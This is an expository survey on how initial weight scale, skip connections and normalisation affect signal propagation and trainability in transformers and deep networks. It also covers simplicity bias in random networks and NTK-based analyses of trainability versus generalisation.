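Most large language models are transformers, and a transformer can lose information in a way that the networks discussed so far cannot. It represents one input as many vectors and repeatedly mixes them. If the mixing is too thorough, the vectors become identical and the network can no longer distinguish the parts of its input. The scale of the initial weights affects how fast this happens, as do the skip connections and normalisation layers that nearly all transformers have.

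### How attention mixes tokens

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token by a vector of d numbers. Vision transformers do the same with patches of an image. Attention lets each token take in information from the others. Three weight matrices turn each token's vector into a query, a key and a value. The attention score between two tokens is the dot product of one token's query and the other's key, divided by √d. The softmax function exponentiates a token's scores and divides the results by their sum, which gives positive weights that add up to 1. The token's output is the weighted average of all the tokens' values. A small fully connected network, the MLP, then processes each token separately.

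Attention and the MLP are both residual branches. LayerNorm subtracts the mean from each token's vector and rescales it to a standard size, while RMSNorm only rescales. The original transformer used post-norm, which normalises the sum of the skip path and the branch. Pre-norm normalises only the branch's input and leaves the skip path unchanged.

### Rank collapse and entropy collapse

In *Two Failure Modes of Deep Transformers and How to Avoid Them*, Giorlandino and Goldt (2025) calculated how the query and key weights affect a transformer before training. If these weights are small, all attention scores are close to zero and every token receives nearly the same average of the values. Over many layers, this makes all tokens alike. This is called rank collapse because a matrix with identical rows has rank one. If the weights are large, each token gives almost all its attention to a few others,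 which are determined by the random weights and not by meaning. This is called entropy collapse because the entropy of the attention weights, which measures how evenly they are spread, falls towards zero.

The boundary between the two depends on the standard deviation of the scores, s. Giorlandino and Goldt give the query and key weights a variance of s/d, so LeCun's rule corresponds to s = 1 for tokens whose entries have a mean square of 1. They found the boundary using the random energy model, which the physicist Bernard Derrida introduced in 1981 to describe disordered materials. Each state of the material has a random Gaussian energy, and its probability is an exponential of that energy divided by the sum of the exponentials for all states. The attention weights of one token have the same form at initialisation, with other tokens in place of states. When the material cools past a critical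 temperature, it freezes into a few states. Similarly, when s exceeds a critical value, attention concentrates on a few tokens.

A rough calculation gives this value. For Gaussian scores with standard deviation s, the average of the exponentials comes mostly from scores near s². Among T tokens, about T × e^(−s²/2) have scores that high. While this number is large, many tokens share the attention. When it falls below 1, there is usually no such token, and the few largest scores dominate the sum. The number equals 1 at

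s = √(2 ln T).

For T = 1,024 independent tokens, the critical standard deviation is √(2 ln T) ≈ 3.7. Under LeCun's rule, about 620 of them would share the attention. If the tokens already have a correlation c, their scores differ less, and the critical value rises to √(2 ln T / (1 − c)). The formula is exact only for infinitely long sequences, and Giorlandino and Goldt expect departures from it to begin at half the critical value.

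Below the critical value, a single attention layer without a skip connection makes the tokens of a very long sequence identical. Averaging cancels whatever is peculiar to each token and keeps what they have in common. Skip connections prevent this by adding each token's own vector back. Let a be the number that multiplies the skip path and v/d the variance of the value weights. For normalised tokens with correlation c and evenly spread attention, the correlation after the layer is

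c × (v + a²) / (v × c + a²).

With v = 0.2, a correlation of 0.5 rises to 0.545 when a = 1 but only to 0.512 when a = 2. These increases add up over layers, so a deep transformer may need stronger skip connections than a shallow one. Skip connections do not fix entropy collapse, because the attention weights remain frozen on arbitrary tokens.

Giorlandino and Goldt combined this update with the mean-field formulas for the MLP to draw a trainability diagram for a 60-layer version of BERT. BERT is a post-norm model that predicts hidden words from the text on both sides. In the diagram, the network is trainable when the query and key weights are small and the skip connections are strong.

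They tested it on a collection of simple children's stories. With a common library's default query and key weights, which put s at about 1.4% of its critical value, 60-layer models learned when the skip strength a was 1.5 or 2 but not when it was 1. With s at 1.27 times its critical value, 12-layer models failed at all three skip strengths, and they were too shallow for rank collapse to be the cause. All the runs used the same learning rate and a single pass through the data, so some of the failed models might have trained under other settings. The default weights are so small that entropy collapse is unlikely at the start, although query and key weights can grow during training.

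According to the theory, the gradients of the query and key weights vanish as sequences get longer, because when a token spreads its attention over thousands of others, changing one score hardly affects the average. This makes it unclear how attention learns at all. Giorlandino and Goldt point out that the token vectors still receive a gradient through the skip connections. After one update, pairs of tokens no longer all have the same correlation, so the vanishing result, which assumes they do, no longer applies.

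Another remedy is to subtract the average value vector from the output of attention, which removes the part that all tokens share. In preliminary experiments, 30-layer models with this change trained in settings where ordinary ones failed. Luther and Seung used the same idea in their centred ReLU networks to keep different inputs apart.

### Why post-norm transformers collapse more easily

*Why Post-Norm Transformers Collapse* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) studies 48-layer transformers that generate text. Each token in these models attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so at initialisation it receives roughly the average of those tokens. Subtracting this average from the attention layers removed most of the growth in similarity.

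How fast tokens become alike depends on how much attention adds relative to what is already on the skip path. Post-norm rescales the skip path to a standard size at every layer, so the ratio of attention's variance to the skip path's variance stays constant, at about 1/9 under the paper's initialisation. In a pre-norm network, the skip path keeps growing, and the ratio falls roughly in inverse proportion to the layer number. De and Smith found the same effect in image classifiers with batch normalisation.

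The two designs also scale gradients differently. Post-norm divides the whole gradient by the size of the signal before normalisation, including the part that travels along the skip path, whereas pre-norm divides only the part that passes through the branch. In a collapsing post-norm run, the signal before normalisation suddenly grew and the gradients in early layers fell by orders of magnitude, leaving little gradient to separate the tokens again.

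Whether the post-norm model trained stably depended on the learning rate as well as the initialisation. With the same initial scale, it trained stably for 40,000 steps at a peak learning rate of 0.0006, but collapsed after about 2,600 steps at 0.0008. After the collapse, its loss stayed close to that of a model that ignores context and predicts each token according to how common it is. Wang and colleagues do not know what triggers the collapse at a particular step.

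Koubbi, Geshkovski and Rigollet (2026), in *Homogenized Transformers*, analysed a simplified transformer with attention and normalisation but no MLPs. They proved that tokens can cluster even when each layer has different random weights and an average effect of zero. With Gaussian weights, the strength of the accumulated random mixing is proportional to η²L/H, where L is the number of layers, H is the number of attention heads (parallel copies of attention whose outputs the model averages) and η is the factor that multiplies each branch. Setting η to 1/√L therefore keeps the mixing bounded at any depth, and the same factor keeps the variance bounded in residual image classifiers.

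### OLMo 2's change of initial weights

OLMo 2 is a family of open language models from the Allen Institute for AI. Walsh, Soldaini and colleagues (2025) explain in *2 OLMo 2 Furious* that the previous version had spikes in its loss and gradients, and that larger models had more of them. They traced part of the problem to the initial weights.

The earlier model made some initial weights smaller in later layers. In a model of width d, the matrices that take in a branch's input had a standard deviation of 1/√d, and those that produce its output had 1/√(2dl) in layer l. At a width of 4,096, the input matrices have a standard deviation of 0.016 in every layer, while that of the output matrices falls from 0.011 in the first layer to 0.002 in layer 32. OLMo 2 uses 0.02 for every weight. Fixup and SkipInit relied on scaling down their branches, but their networks had no normalisation layers.

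To compare the two schemes before training, Walsh and colleagues passed 50 documents through randomly initialised models and measured a growth exponent:

λ = (1/L) × ln(‖v′‖ / ‖v‖).

Here L is the number of layers, and v and v′ are the average activation vectors at the first and last layers. They calculated a second exponent from the gradients in the same way. An exponent of 0.1 over 32 layers would mean growth by a factor of about 25. Both exponents were closer to zero with the new weights at all the widths they tried. The formula resembles Kogler and colleagues' Lyapunov exponent.

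They then trained models under conditions chosen to provoke spikes quickly. Their spike score is the percentage of steps at which a quantity lies at least seven standard deviations from its average over the last 1,000 steps. For the size of the gradient, the score fell from 0.40% with the old weights to 0.03% with the new ones. The loss had no spikes with the new weights.

The new weights also made training converge slightly more slowly, and Walsh and colleagues compensated by adjusting other settings. The evidence is therefore about stability. The full training runs of the two generations can't show whether the new weights improve the final loss, because the training data also changed.

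Other changes to OLMo 2 make parts of the initialisation less important. The model normalises its queries and keys before computing attention scores, which cancels the overall scale of the query and key weights. Without this step, and with inputs of unit mean square, weights with a standard deviation of 0.02 at width 4,096 would give the scores a standard deviation of 0.02² × 4,096 ≈ 1.6. This is below the critical value of about 4.1 that Giorlandino and Goldt's formula gives for a sequence of 4,096 tokens. The initial scores would therefore be safe without normalisation, but normalisation also limits the scores later, when the weights have grown.

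### Warmup can compensate for a poor start

Most transformer recipes begin with warmup, when the learning rate rises gradually from zero. This keeps the first updates small, which matters most when the initial gradients are large or uneven. Walsh and colleagues made spikes appear quickly mainly by shortening the warmup. A long warmup can therefore hide differences between initialisations that would appear with a short one.

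The best warmup length depends on the optimiser. In *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025) trained a 124-million-parameter model for 128,000 steps, with warmups of 2,000, 8,000 and 32,000 steps. Moderate lengths generally worked best, but several optimisers gained from longer ones. Lion, which uses only the sign of each component of its averaged gradient, overtook AdamW (Adam with a separate weight-decay step) with warmups of 8,000 or 32,000 steps.

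Comparing initial scales at a single warmup length can therefore mislead in the same way as comparing them at a single learning rate.

### Replacing LayerNorm with a fixed curve

Some recent transformers replace LayerNorm with tanh(αx) or erf(αx), applied to each number entering a branch, where α is a learnable scalar. Both functions limit large values, as LayerNorm does, but they do not adapt to the size of the whole vector. *Subcritical Signal Propagation at Initialization in Normalization-Free Transformers* (Alekseev, 2026) shows why this makes the initial weights matter more.

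In a pre-norm transformer, every block adds about the same amount of variance to the skip path, so the variance q grows in proportion to the block number b. LayerNorm divides the vector by √q, which shrinks the squared gradient passing through it by a factor of q. Each block therefore multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 1 + ζ/b, where ζ is a constant no greater than 1. The product of these factors grows slowly, as b^ζ.

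With tanh or erf, q still grows in proportion to b, but the gradient shrinks less. Almost no gradient passes through numbers far from zero, where the curve is flat, but the share of numbers near zero falls only as 1/√q, and these pass gradient easily. Each block therefore multiplies the mean squared gradient by about 1 + k/√b, where k is another constant, and the product grows roughly as e^(2k√b). This is slower than exponential growth but eventually faster than any power of b.

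For the default weights of a standard vision transformer, ζ is about 0.67. At this value, the mean squared gradient grows about sixfold from block 128 to block 8 with LayerNorm, and more than fiftyfold with erf and α = 1. Doubling all the value, output and MLP weights makes k four times as large but leaves ζ unchanged, because ζ depends only on the ratio between the contributions of attention and the MLP.

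Alekseev's experiments on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories, agreed with this. Pre-norm networks kept learning at about the same rate as depth increased, and stayed stable when he enlarged these weights up to fourfold. Networks with erf failed beyond a certain depth or weight scale, and failed sooner when α was larger. A lower learning rate, a longer warmup or a smaller α made them more stable, but starting α at 0.1 slowed learning considerably. He ran each setting once, usually for 10 to 20 passes through the data, so the results describe early trainability, not final accuracy.

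### Keeping the signal steady throughout training

*mHC* (Xie, Wei and colleagues, 2025), a paper from DeepSeek, builds signal preservation into the architecture, so that it does not depend on the initial weights alone. The paper concerns hyper-connections, which replace a transformer's single skip path with several parallel paths and mix them at each layer using a small learned matrix.

Unlike an ordinary skip path, the parallel streams pass the signal through a product of many learned matrices. In a model with 27 billion parameters and four streams, this product could amplify a signal up to about 3,000 times. At around step 12,000, the model's loss jumped and its gradients became unstable.

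Xie and colleagues require every mixing matrix to be doubly stochastic, meaning its entries are non-negative and every row and column adds up to 1. Such a matrix preserves the average of the streams and cannot increase the signal's norm. The product of doubly stochastic matrices is also doubly stochastic, so both properties hold across any number of layers. To enforce the constraint, the model exponentiates the learned entries to make them positive, then alternately rescales the columns and rows 20 times. The result is only approximately doubly stochastic, and the largest amplification was a factor of about 1.6.

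This is weaker than isometry, because differences between the streams can still shrink. With two streams, a matrix that keeps 90% of each and takes 10% from the other multiplies their difference by 0.8. After 20 such layers, about 1% of the original difference remains, although each branch adds new differences.

The constrained model's final training loss was 0.021 lower than that of the same model with ordinary skip connections. The table gives scores for the 27-billion-parameter models on tests of difficult reasoning (BBH), school mathematics (GSM8K), competition mathematics (MATH) and general knowledge (MMLU).

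| Connections | BBH | GSM8K | MATH | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 43.8 | 46.7 | 22.0 | 59.0 |
| Unconstrained hyper-connections | 48.9 | 53.2 | 26.4 | 63.0 |
| Constrained hyper-connections | 51.0 | 53.8 | 26.0 | 63.4 |

Most of the improvement came from having several streams, since the unconstrained version also did much better than the ordinary one. The constraint made training stable and added smaller gains on most tests.

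### Why a lower loss is not yet a different bias

Of these studies, only the work on hyper-connections links better signal propagation to a lower final loss in a large language model. Giorlandino and Goldt, Wang and colleagues, and Alekseev mainly tested whether transformers learn at all or how quickly they start learning. OLMo 2's new initial weights made training more stable but slightly slower.

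Even the lower loss does not show that better signal propagation changed the model's inductive bias, because the two models did not fit their training data equally well. The model with the lower loss also had extra connections that could help it represent the data.

Language models make the comparison harder because they are often trained on most of their text only once. The longest runs by Semenov and colleagues, for example, used almost 50 billion tokens from a set of 100 billion. Such a model does not interpolate its data, and its training loss is close to its loss on new text. A lower loss on new text may therefore mean only that training has progressed further.

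A better test would compare what models can do when each is stopped at the same loss. Semenov and colleagues note that performance on other tasks usually improves as the loss falls, but they cite exceptions. The benchmark scores for hyper-connections come from models with different losses, so differences in the scores could come from a change in bias or from better training. Studies of small initialisation and reasoning, covered in a later section, give more direct evidence on whether the initial scale changes what a language model learns.

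## Which functions does an untrained network already favour?

Networks with a handful of yes-or-no inputs are a better test of the bias account than large language models, which rarely fit their training data perfectly and could compute far too many functions to list. Researchers can draw random weights for such a small network, record exactly which function it computes, and repeat this millions of times. The fraction of draws that produce a function f estimates the function prior P(f), the probability that a network with freshly drawn weights computes f. Researchers can then train the network and check whether it tends to learn functions that were already common before training.

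### Counting functions

*Deep Learning Generalizes Because the Parameter-Function Map Is Biased Towards Simple Functions* (Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis, 2018) used ReLU networks with seven binary inputs, two hidden layers of 40 units each, and one binary output. The inputs have 2⁷ = 128 possible combinations, so listing a function's outputs in a fixed order gives a string of 128 zeros and ones. There are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, such strings. If all of them were equally likely, ten billion draws would almost certainly all give different functions.

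Some functions came up repeatedly. The probability of the r-th most common function was close to 1/(88.7 × r), where 88.7 is the natural logarithm of 2¹²⁸. This curve gives the most common function a probability of about 1%. If the curve also holds for functions too rare to sample directly, the probabilities span about 39 orders of magnitude. Changing the weight distribution had very little effect on the curve.

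All the common functions were simple, meaning they had short descriptions. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string is the length of the shortest computer program that prints it. A string that repeats "01" 64 times has a short program, but most strings of 128 random digits have no program much shorter than the string itself. If coin flips choose the bits of a program, a given program of K bits comes up with probability 2⁻ᴷ, so strings with short programs appear far more often.

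A network is not a general-purpose computer, but a similar bound applies to many systems that turn random inputs into outputs. Valle Pérez and colleagues applied it to neural networks by treating the weights as the input and the function as the output:

P(f) ≤ 2^(−a × K(f) + b)

K(f) is an estimate of the function's complexity, and a and b depend on the network but not on the function. If a is 1, each extra bit of complexity halves the highest probability a function can have. The bound implies that if some functions are much more common than others, the common ones must be simple, though a simple function can still be rare. It doesn't prove that a network favours any functions.

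No program can calculate Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so Valle Pérez and colleagues used a measure based on Lempel-Ziv compression, which counts the new patterns found when reading the string of a function's outputs from one end. For strings of 128 digits, the scores run from 7 for a function that always gives the same output to about 180. Other measures gave similar results, including the size of the smallest logical formula for the function. Results were also similar for four-layer convolutional networks labelling 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, where complexity was measured as the share of images whose label changes when the image changes slightly.

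*Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (Mingard, Rees and colleagues, 2023) reviews related mathematical results. De Palma, Kiani and Lloyd used the Gaussian description of wide networks to show that random networks compute functions much less sensitive to input changes than randomly chosen functions. A 2019 proof shows that, for a single-layer network without biases and with random weights, every possible number of 1s is equally likely in the output string, which lists the network's output for each possible binary input. With seven inputs, the string of all zeros therefore has a probability of about 1 in 128, compared with 1 in 3 × 10³⁸ if all functions were equally likely.

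### Weakening the preference for simplicity

These results show that simple functions are common before training, but some other property of the networks might explain why they generalise after training. Testing this requires changing the prior while keeping the architecture fixed, which is hard with ReLU because a ReLU network's prior barely depends on the weights' scale. In *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) used tanh instead, because raising σ_w moves a tanh network from the edge of chaos into the chaotic phase.

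Their networks had seven inputs and ten layers of 40 units, with weights of variance σ_w²/n. They drew 10⁸ sets of weights at several values of σ_w from 1 to 8. At σ_w = 1, the prior was close to that of a ReLU network. As σ_w increased, the preference for simple functions weakened.

This happens because the chaotic phase drives similar inputs apart. In the limit of infinite depth and very large σ_w, the output for each input is an independent coin flip, so every Boolean function of seven inputs has the same probability, 2⁻¹²⁸.

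At σ_w = 8 the network is still far from this limit. Mingard and colleagues estimate that the simplest functions are about 10²⁵ times more probable than the average function. Random draws still almost always gave complex functions, because the number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2ᴷ, which outweighs the bias. If the probability of each function falls as 2⁻ᴷ, the two effects cancel and a random network is about equally likely to land at any level of complexity, which is roughly what they found at σ_w = 1. If the probability falls only as 2^(−0.8K), the total probability at each level grows as 2^(0.2K), so a random network is about a million times more likely to have complexity 150 than complexity 50.

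### Equal fit, different predictions

Mingard and colleagues then used a variant of SGD to train the networks on 64 of the 128 inputs, from 1,000 random initialisations for each target function. They stopped each run as soon as the network classified all 64 inputs correctly, then tested the network on the other 64. About 2 × 10¹⁹ functions fit any such training set, and a learner that picked among them at random would be right half the time on the test inputs.

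On simple targets, networks that started at σ_w = 8 made significantly more test errors than those that started at σ_w = 1. The most common function learned from σ_w = 1 was typically simpler than the target, while those learned from σ_w = 8 were typically more complex. The gap narrowed as targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both did badly. In another experiment with 100 training inputs, the two starts led to entirely different functions. Out of 10,000 samples, the functions learned from σ_w = 1 had complexities no higher than about 70, and those from σ_w = 8 no lower than about 70.

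This is direct evidence for the bias account. The architecture and the training labels were the same, and every run fitted its training data perfectly, so the gap in test error can't come from a failure to train. Ten layers are few enough that even strongly chaotic networks can reach a perfect fit. In a network of several hundred layers, σ_w = 8 would probably prevent training, making the comparison impossible.

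A preference for simplicity is an advantage only when the target is simple. Averaged over all possible targets, no learner does better than chance, so a network that does well on simple functions must do worse than chance on some others. One example is the parity function, which outputs 1 if the input has an odd number of 1s and 0 if it has an even number, so flipping any bit changes the output. In some tests on parity, networks with σ_w = 1 did worse than random guessing.

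ReLU networks help test whether large weights themselves harm generalisation. Changing σ_w only rescales the output of a ReLU network without biases, so the sign of the output, and therefore P(f), doesn't depend on σ_w. Small random biases change this only slightly. The journal's *Peer Review File* includes results for such networks trained from different initial scales. With cross-entropy, the usual loss for classification, they still generalised well when σ_w was large. This supports the prior-based explanation, since large weights did little harm where they left the prior unchanged.

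The result was different with a squared-error loss, which pulls the output towards −1 or 1. A larger σ_w then worsened generalisation in both tanh and ReLU networks. The prior over yes-or-no functions hardly changed with σ_w in ReLU networks, so it can't explain their result. The scale of the weights must also have some other effect on which solution training finds.

### From the prior to networks trained by SGD

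Imagine training a network by drawing random weights over and over until one set happens to fit all the training data. This would rule out every function that disagrees with the data and leave the relative probabilities of the others unchanged. If one fitting function was 1,000 times more common than another before training, it would still be 1,000 times more common afterwards. In the language of Bayes' rule, the posterior probability of a fitting function f is

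P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S),

where S is the training set and P(S) is the probability that a random network fits it.

SGD doesn't work this way, since it moves the weights step by step from one starting point. Valle Pérez and colleagues simply assumed that it samples the weights that fit the data almost uniformly. Under that assumption, a theorem turns the prior into a limit on the average test error ε. For m training examples, with probability at least 1 − δ,

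−ln(1 − ε) ≤ (ln(1/P(S)) + ln(2m/δ)) / (m − 1).

Suppose there are 10,000 examples, each with one of two possible labels, and δ is 0.05. If all functions are equally likely, P(S) is 2⁻¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ and the limit is about 50%, no better than guessing. If the prior favours functions like the target so strongly that P(S) is e⁻¹⁰⁰⁰, the limit is just under 10%. Even then, random draws would never find a network that fits the examples in practice, which is why training needs SGD.

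Mingard and colleagues tested whether networks trained by SGD follow the prior. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)ᵐ. For 64 examples, this is about 0.001 for a function wrong on 10% of inputs and 6 × 10⁻¹⁵ for one wrong on 40%. At each level of complexity, they averaged this probability over the five functions closest to the target, then multiplied it by the prior probability of that level. The result predicts how complex the learned functions should be, without using any information about SGD.

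The predictions captured the main trends in the trained networks for three targets, several training-set sizes and both values of σ_w. With σ_w = 8, the data make each wrong function much less likely, but complex functions have so much prior probability that they still dominate. *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler? Well, almost* (2021), an earlier paper by some of the same researchers, also found that SGD and random sampling choose functions with similar probabilities across several architectures and datasets. The agreement is approximate, and neither paper rules out additional biases from SGD itself.

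### Do the results apply to ordinary networks?

According to the *Peer Review File*, one of the journal's referees called a ten-layer network with seven yes-or-no inputs "extremely unrealistic" and opposed publication. Mingard and colleagues replied that physicists learned much about magnets from the Ising model, which is far simpler than any real magnet. They also added experiments with 128 inputs, in which networks with an ordinary σ_w again learned simple functions but not complex ones. Larger values of σ_w made even the simple functions harder to learn.

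They also trained tanh networks of width 200 on 1,000 images from MNIST or 5,000 from CIFAR-10, stopping at 100% training accuracy. Test error rose with σ_w and with depth, and greater depth pushes a chaotic network's outputs further apart. The initial scale made less difference when they made the target more complex by giving a quarter or half of the MNIST training images random labels. The image results held at other learning rates, batch sizes and widths, so they probably aren't due to a learning rate that happened to suit small weights. But nobody can list all the functions an image classifier can represent, so the link to the prior is less direct than in the small networks.

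The size of σ_w is a more serious limit. LeCun's rule corresponds to σ_w = 1 and He's to σ_w = √2 ≈ 1.41, while σ_w = 8 gives the weights 64 times the variance they have under LeCun's rule. In ten-layer networks, the distribution of complexity began to change appreciably only at about σ_w = 1.5. Reducing σ_w below 1 made little difference, even when the weights were so small that the network was almost linear. Choosing between the two standard rules would therefore hardly affect the prior of a ten-layer network. In deeper networks, the distribution would begin to change closer to σ_w = 1.

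Mingard and colleagues distinguish between why large networks generalise at all and how to make a good network slightly better. Their evidence is about the first question, but practitioners choosing an initialisation are usually concerned with the second.

Stopping at the first perfect fit also favours the prior. Ordinary training often continues long after that point, with weight decay and other regularisation, and can keep changing the function. These experiments show that the initial scale can determine which function a network reaches first, but they don't show whether the network would keep that function with further training.

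### An untrained classifier's favourite class

Many untrained classifiers give most inputs the same label, regardless of what the inputs contain. Francazi and colleagues described this initial guessing bias in 2024. Bassi, Baity-Jesi and colleagues (2026) connected it to the mean-field theory of order and chaos in *When Bias Meets Trainability*.

When many inputs pass through one random network, the values at each output unit scatter around a centre that depends on the weights and usually isn't zero. If the centres for two classes are far apart compared with the scatter, the same class gets the higher output for almost every input. Bassi and colleagues measure this with γ, the variance of the centres divided by the variance of the values around them. Luther and Seung split the variance in the same way, separating a unit's average from its variation across inputs.

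Two unrelated inputs have the centre in common but not the scatter, so their covariance equals the variance of the centres. Dividing this by the total variance gives their correlation:

c = γ / (1 + γ).

The correlation c that determines whether a deep network can distinguish inputs therefore also determines how unbalanced its initial predictions are. The table applies their formula to a two-class classifier. The last column gives the share of inputs assigned to the more often predicted class in a median draw of the weights.

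| Correlation c | γ | Share in the larger class |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.11 | 59% |
| 0.5 | 1 | 75% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 98% |
| 0.99 | 99 | almost 100% |

In the ordered phase and at the edge of chaos, c approaches 1 with depth, so a deep network initially assigns nearly every input to one class. Far enough into the chaotic phase, c settles below 0.5 and the initial predictions are fairly balanced between classes. Bassi and colleagues conclude that the most trainable networks start out strongly biased toward one class, although Francazi and colleagues had suggested that balanced networks would learn fastest.

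For tanh, this conclusion depends on random biases. Because tanh is symmetric around zero, two uncorrelated inputs remain uncorrelated at every layer of a wide network without biases, and γ stays at 0. This includes σ_w = 1, the critical point where Combette and colleagues found that information about inputs survives to any depth. A network can therefore be trainable without initial guessing bias, though the two often occur together.

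The bias doesn't persist through successful training. Bassi and colleagues trained 100-layer networks of width 1,000 to sort pictures of clothing into two groups. The tanh network at the edge of chaos began with the strongest bias, lost it early in training and learned fastest. The balanced chaotic network never reached high accuracy. In the ordered phase, the bias lasted longer, but accuracy eventually jumped to about the same level as at the edge of chaos, possibly because Adam can move weights whose gradients are tiny. All runs used the same learning rate, so the chaotic networks might have done better with a different one.

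Initial guessing bias is closely related to simplicity bias, because a function that always gives the same label is also the simplest function. A constant function can't fit training data with two labels, so a preference for one class can't persist after a perfect fit, whereas a network can still prefer the simplest function that fits the data. Simplicity bias is also more than a preference for unbalanced labels. Mingard and colleagues note that, among functions with equal numbers of 0s and 1s, random networks still produce regular patterns such as 0101… much more often than average.

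Initial guessing bias is temporary, but it can distort comparisons of training settings. In chaotic ReLU networks, the gradients for examples of the favoured class can be zero while those for other classes explode, so the network learns the classes at very different speeds. Bassi and colleagues warn that a short tuning run may therefore select settings that happen to suit particular classes.

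## Do the settings that make very deep networks trainable also make them generalise?

In a suitable limit of infinite width, the initial settings determine both how fast training fits the data and what the trained network predicts on new inputs. Both follow from the neural tangent kernel (NTK), which researchers can calculate from σ_w, σ_b, the depth and the activation function. A setting that is good for trainability can still be bad for generalisation, and vice versa. For example, very deep chaotic networks can fit their training labels easily and still do no better than guessing on new images.

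### How one kernel sets both speed and predictions

All inputs pass through the same weights, so a training step on one example also changes the output on others. The NTK measures by how much. For a network with a single output f, its value for two inputs x and x′ is

Θ(x, x′) = sum over all weights and biases θ of ∂f(x)/∂θ × ∂f(x′)/∂θ.

If the loss is half the squared error, a small gradient step on x′ changes the output on x by about −η × Θ(x, x′) × (f(x′) − y′), where η is the learning rate and y′ is the correct label for x′.

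In an ordinary network, the kernel Θ changes as the weights move. In 2018, Jacot, Gabriel and Hongler proved that it stays constant during training in the infinite-width limit, where there are so many weights that each hardly moves. In this limit, almost every random draw of the initial weights also gives the same kernel. *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026) explains that the network's outputs throughout training, and therefore its generalisation, can then be calculated exactly from the initial kernel.

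Let X be the training inputs and Y their labels. Averaged over random draws of the weights, the outputs on the training inputs after time t are

(I − e^(−ηΘ(X, X)t)) Y,

and the fully trained network's output on a new input x is

Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y.

The matrix Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ is called the mean predictor.

Two training examples with labels +1 and −1 are enough to show how this works. Let p be the kernel value of each example with itself and r the value between them. The network fits the two labels at a rate of η(p − r). If a new input has kernel values k₁ and k₂ with the two examples, the final prediction for it is

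(k₁ − k₂) / (p − r).

The difference p − r sets the speed of training and scales the prediction. A large p − r makes the labels easy to fit but shrinks the output on new inputs unless k₁ − k₂ is also large.

Raising the learning rate η can only partly make up for a small p − r. The network fits identical labels at the faster rate η(p + r), and gradient descent diverges along that pattern once η exceeds 2/(p + r). The number of steps needed is therefore roughly proportional to (p + r)/(p − r). With more examples, each eigenvector of Θ(X, X) is a pattern of labels, and its eigenvalue sets how fast the network learns that pattern. The ratio then becomes the condition number κ, the largest eigenvalue divided by the smallest.

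### What happens at great depth

Xiao, Pennington and Schoenholz (2020), in *Disentangling Trainability and Generalization in Deep Neural Networks*, worked out how κ and the mean predictor change with depth. They used a formula that builds the kernel one layer at a time:

Θ_new = K_new + χ × Θ.

K is the covariance between the pre-activations for the two inputs, and it accounts for the new layer's own weights and biases. The second term carries the contributions of earlier layers forward. Its factor χ is σ_w² × E[φ′(u₁)φ′(u₂)], where u₁ and u₂ are the two inputs' pre-activations at one unit. When the two inputs are the same, χ is χ₁. If the inputs start at the fixed-point variance q*, the kernel value of an input with itself after l layers is therefore

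p = q* × (1 + χ₁ + χ₁² + … + χ₁^(l−1)).

In the chaotic phase, where χ₁ is above 1, p grows exponentially. The value for two different inputs, r, settles at a constant, because χ is below 1 once their correlation reaches its fixed point c*. The kernel matrix approaches a large multiple of the identity, so κ tends to 1 and the network learns all label patterns at nearly the same speed. But k₁ and k₂ approach the same constant, so the prediction's numerator shrinks while its denominator grows. Training changes the output at each training input but hardly affects it anywhere else. Xiao and colleagues compare such networks to hash functions, which turn similar inputs into unrelated outputs.

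A tiny output could still classify correctly if it had the right sign. But a single trained network also keeps much of its random initial output on new inputs. This follows from a formula in *Analyzing Finite Neural Networks* (Seleznova and Kutyniok, 2020), which describes one random initialisation rather than the average. In a deep chaotic network, the random part doesn't shrink with depth, so it outweighs what the network has learned.

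In the ordered phase, all kernel values approach the same number, q*/(1 − χ₁). The difference p − r shrinks in proportion to l × χ₁^l, so κ grows as 1/(l × χ₁^l). When χ₁ is 0.9, going from 50 to 100 layers multiplies κ by

0.9⁻⁵⁰ × 50/100 ≈ 97,

and gradient descent needs about 97 times as many steps to fit the slowest pattern. But k₁ − k₂ shrinks at the same rate as p − r, so their ratio tends to a limit that still depends on the inputs. The kernel itself loses almost all information about the data, yet a network trained for long enough could still generalise. *Revisiting the Neural Tangent Kernel* (2025) also concludes that the ordered phase can give a well-behaved predictor.

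On the critical line, where χ₁ = 1, p equals l × q* and r approaches a third of p. As the depth l grows, κ levels off at (m + 2)/2 for m training examples, which is 501 for 1,000 examples. Predictions on new inputs shrink in proportion to 1/l. Xiao and colleagues think this decay is slow enough to explain why critically initialised networks with thousands of layers still generalised in earlier experiments.

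The table shows what happens between 50 and 100 layers. The chaotic row assumes that χ is 0.9 for two different inputs at c*.

| Phase | χ₁ | Condition number | Output on new inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordered | 0.9 | grows 97-fold | approaches a limit set by the data |
| Critical | 1 | stays close to (m + 2)/2 | halves |
| Chaotic | 1.1 | falls towards 1 | shrinks about 11,000-fold |

Critical ReLU networks, which follow He's rule, behave similarly. Their condition number κ tends to (m + 3)/3, and their predictions also fall as 1/l. Skip connections do not change the limit of κ.

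Xiao and colleagues conclude that good conditioning seems to lead to poor generalisation in very deep, wide networks. Dropout in the ordered phase is an example. A single dropout layer just before the output adds a fixed amount to p but nothing to r, which keeps κ bounded. But the denominator in the two-example formula then stops shrinking while the numerator continues to shrink, so predictions on new inputs shrink with depth.

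### Tests on CIFAR-10

The largest stable learning rate is inversely proportional to the kernel's largest eigenvalue. It therefore falls exponentially with depth l in the chaotic phase, falls as 1/l on the critical line, and stays roughly constant in the ordered phase.

Xiao and colleagues therefore trained each network at a tenth of its predicted maximum learning rate. They used SGD to train convolutional networks of finite width on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images, across 20 weight variances and 20 depths. Deep in the chaotic phase, every network reached 100% training accuracy, but test accuracy was around 10%, the same as guessing. In the ordered phase, training accuracy fell with depth, at about the depth scale ξ, while generalisation improved. They ran a similar experiment with fully connected networks and 16,000 images.

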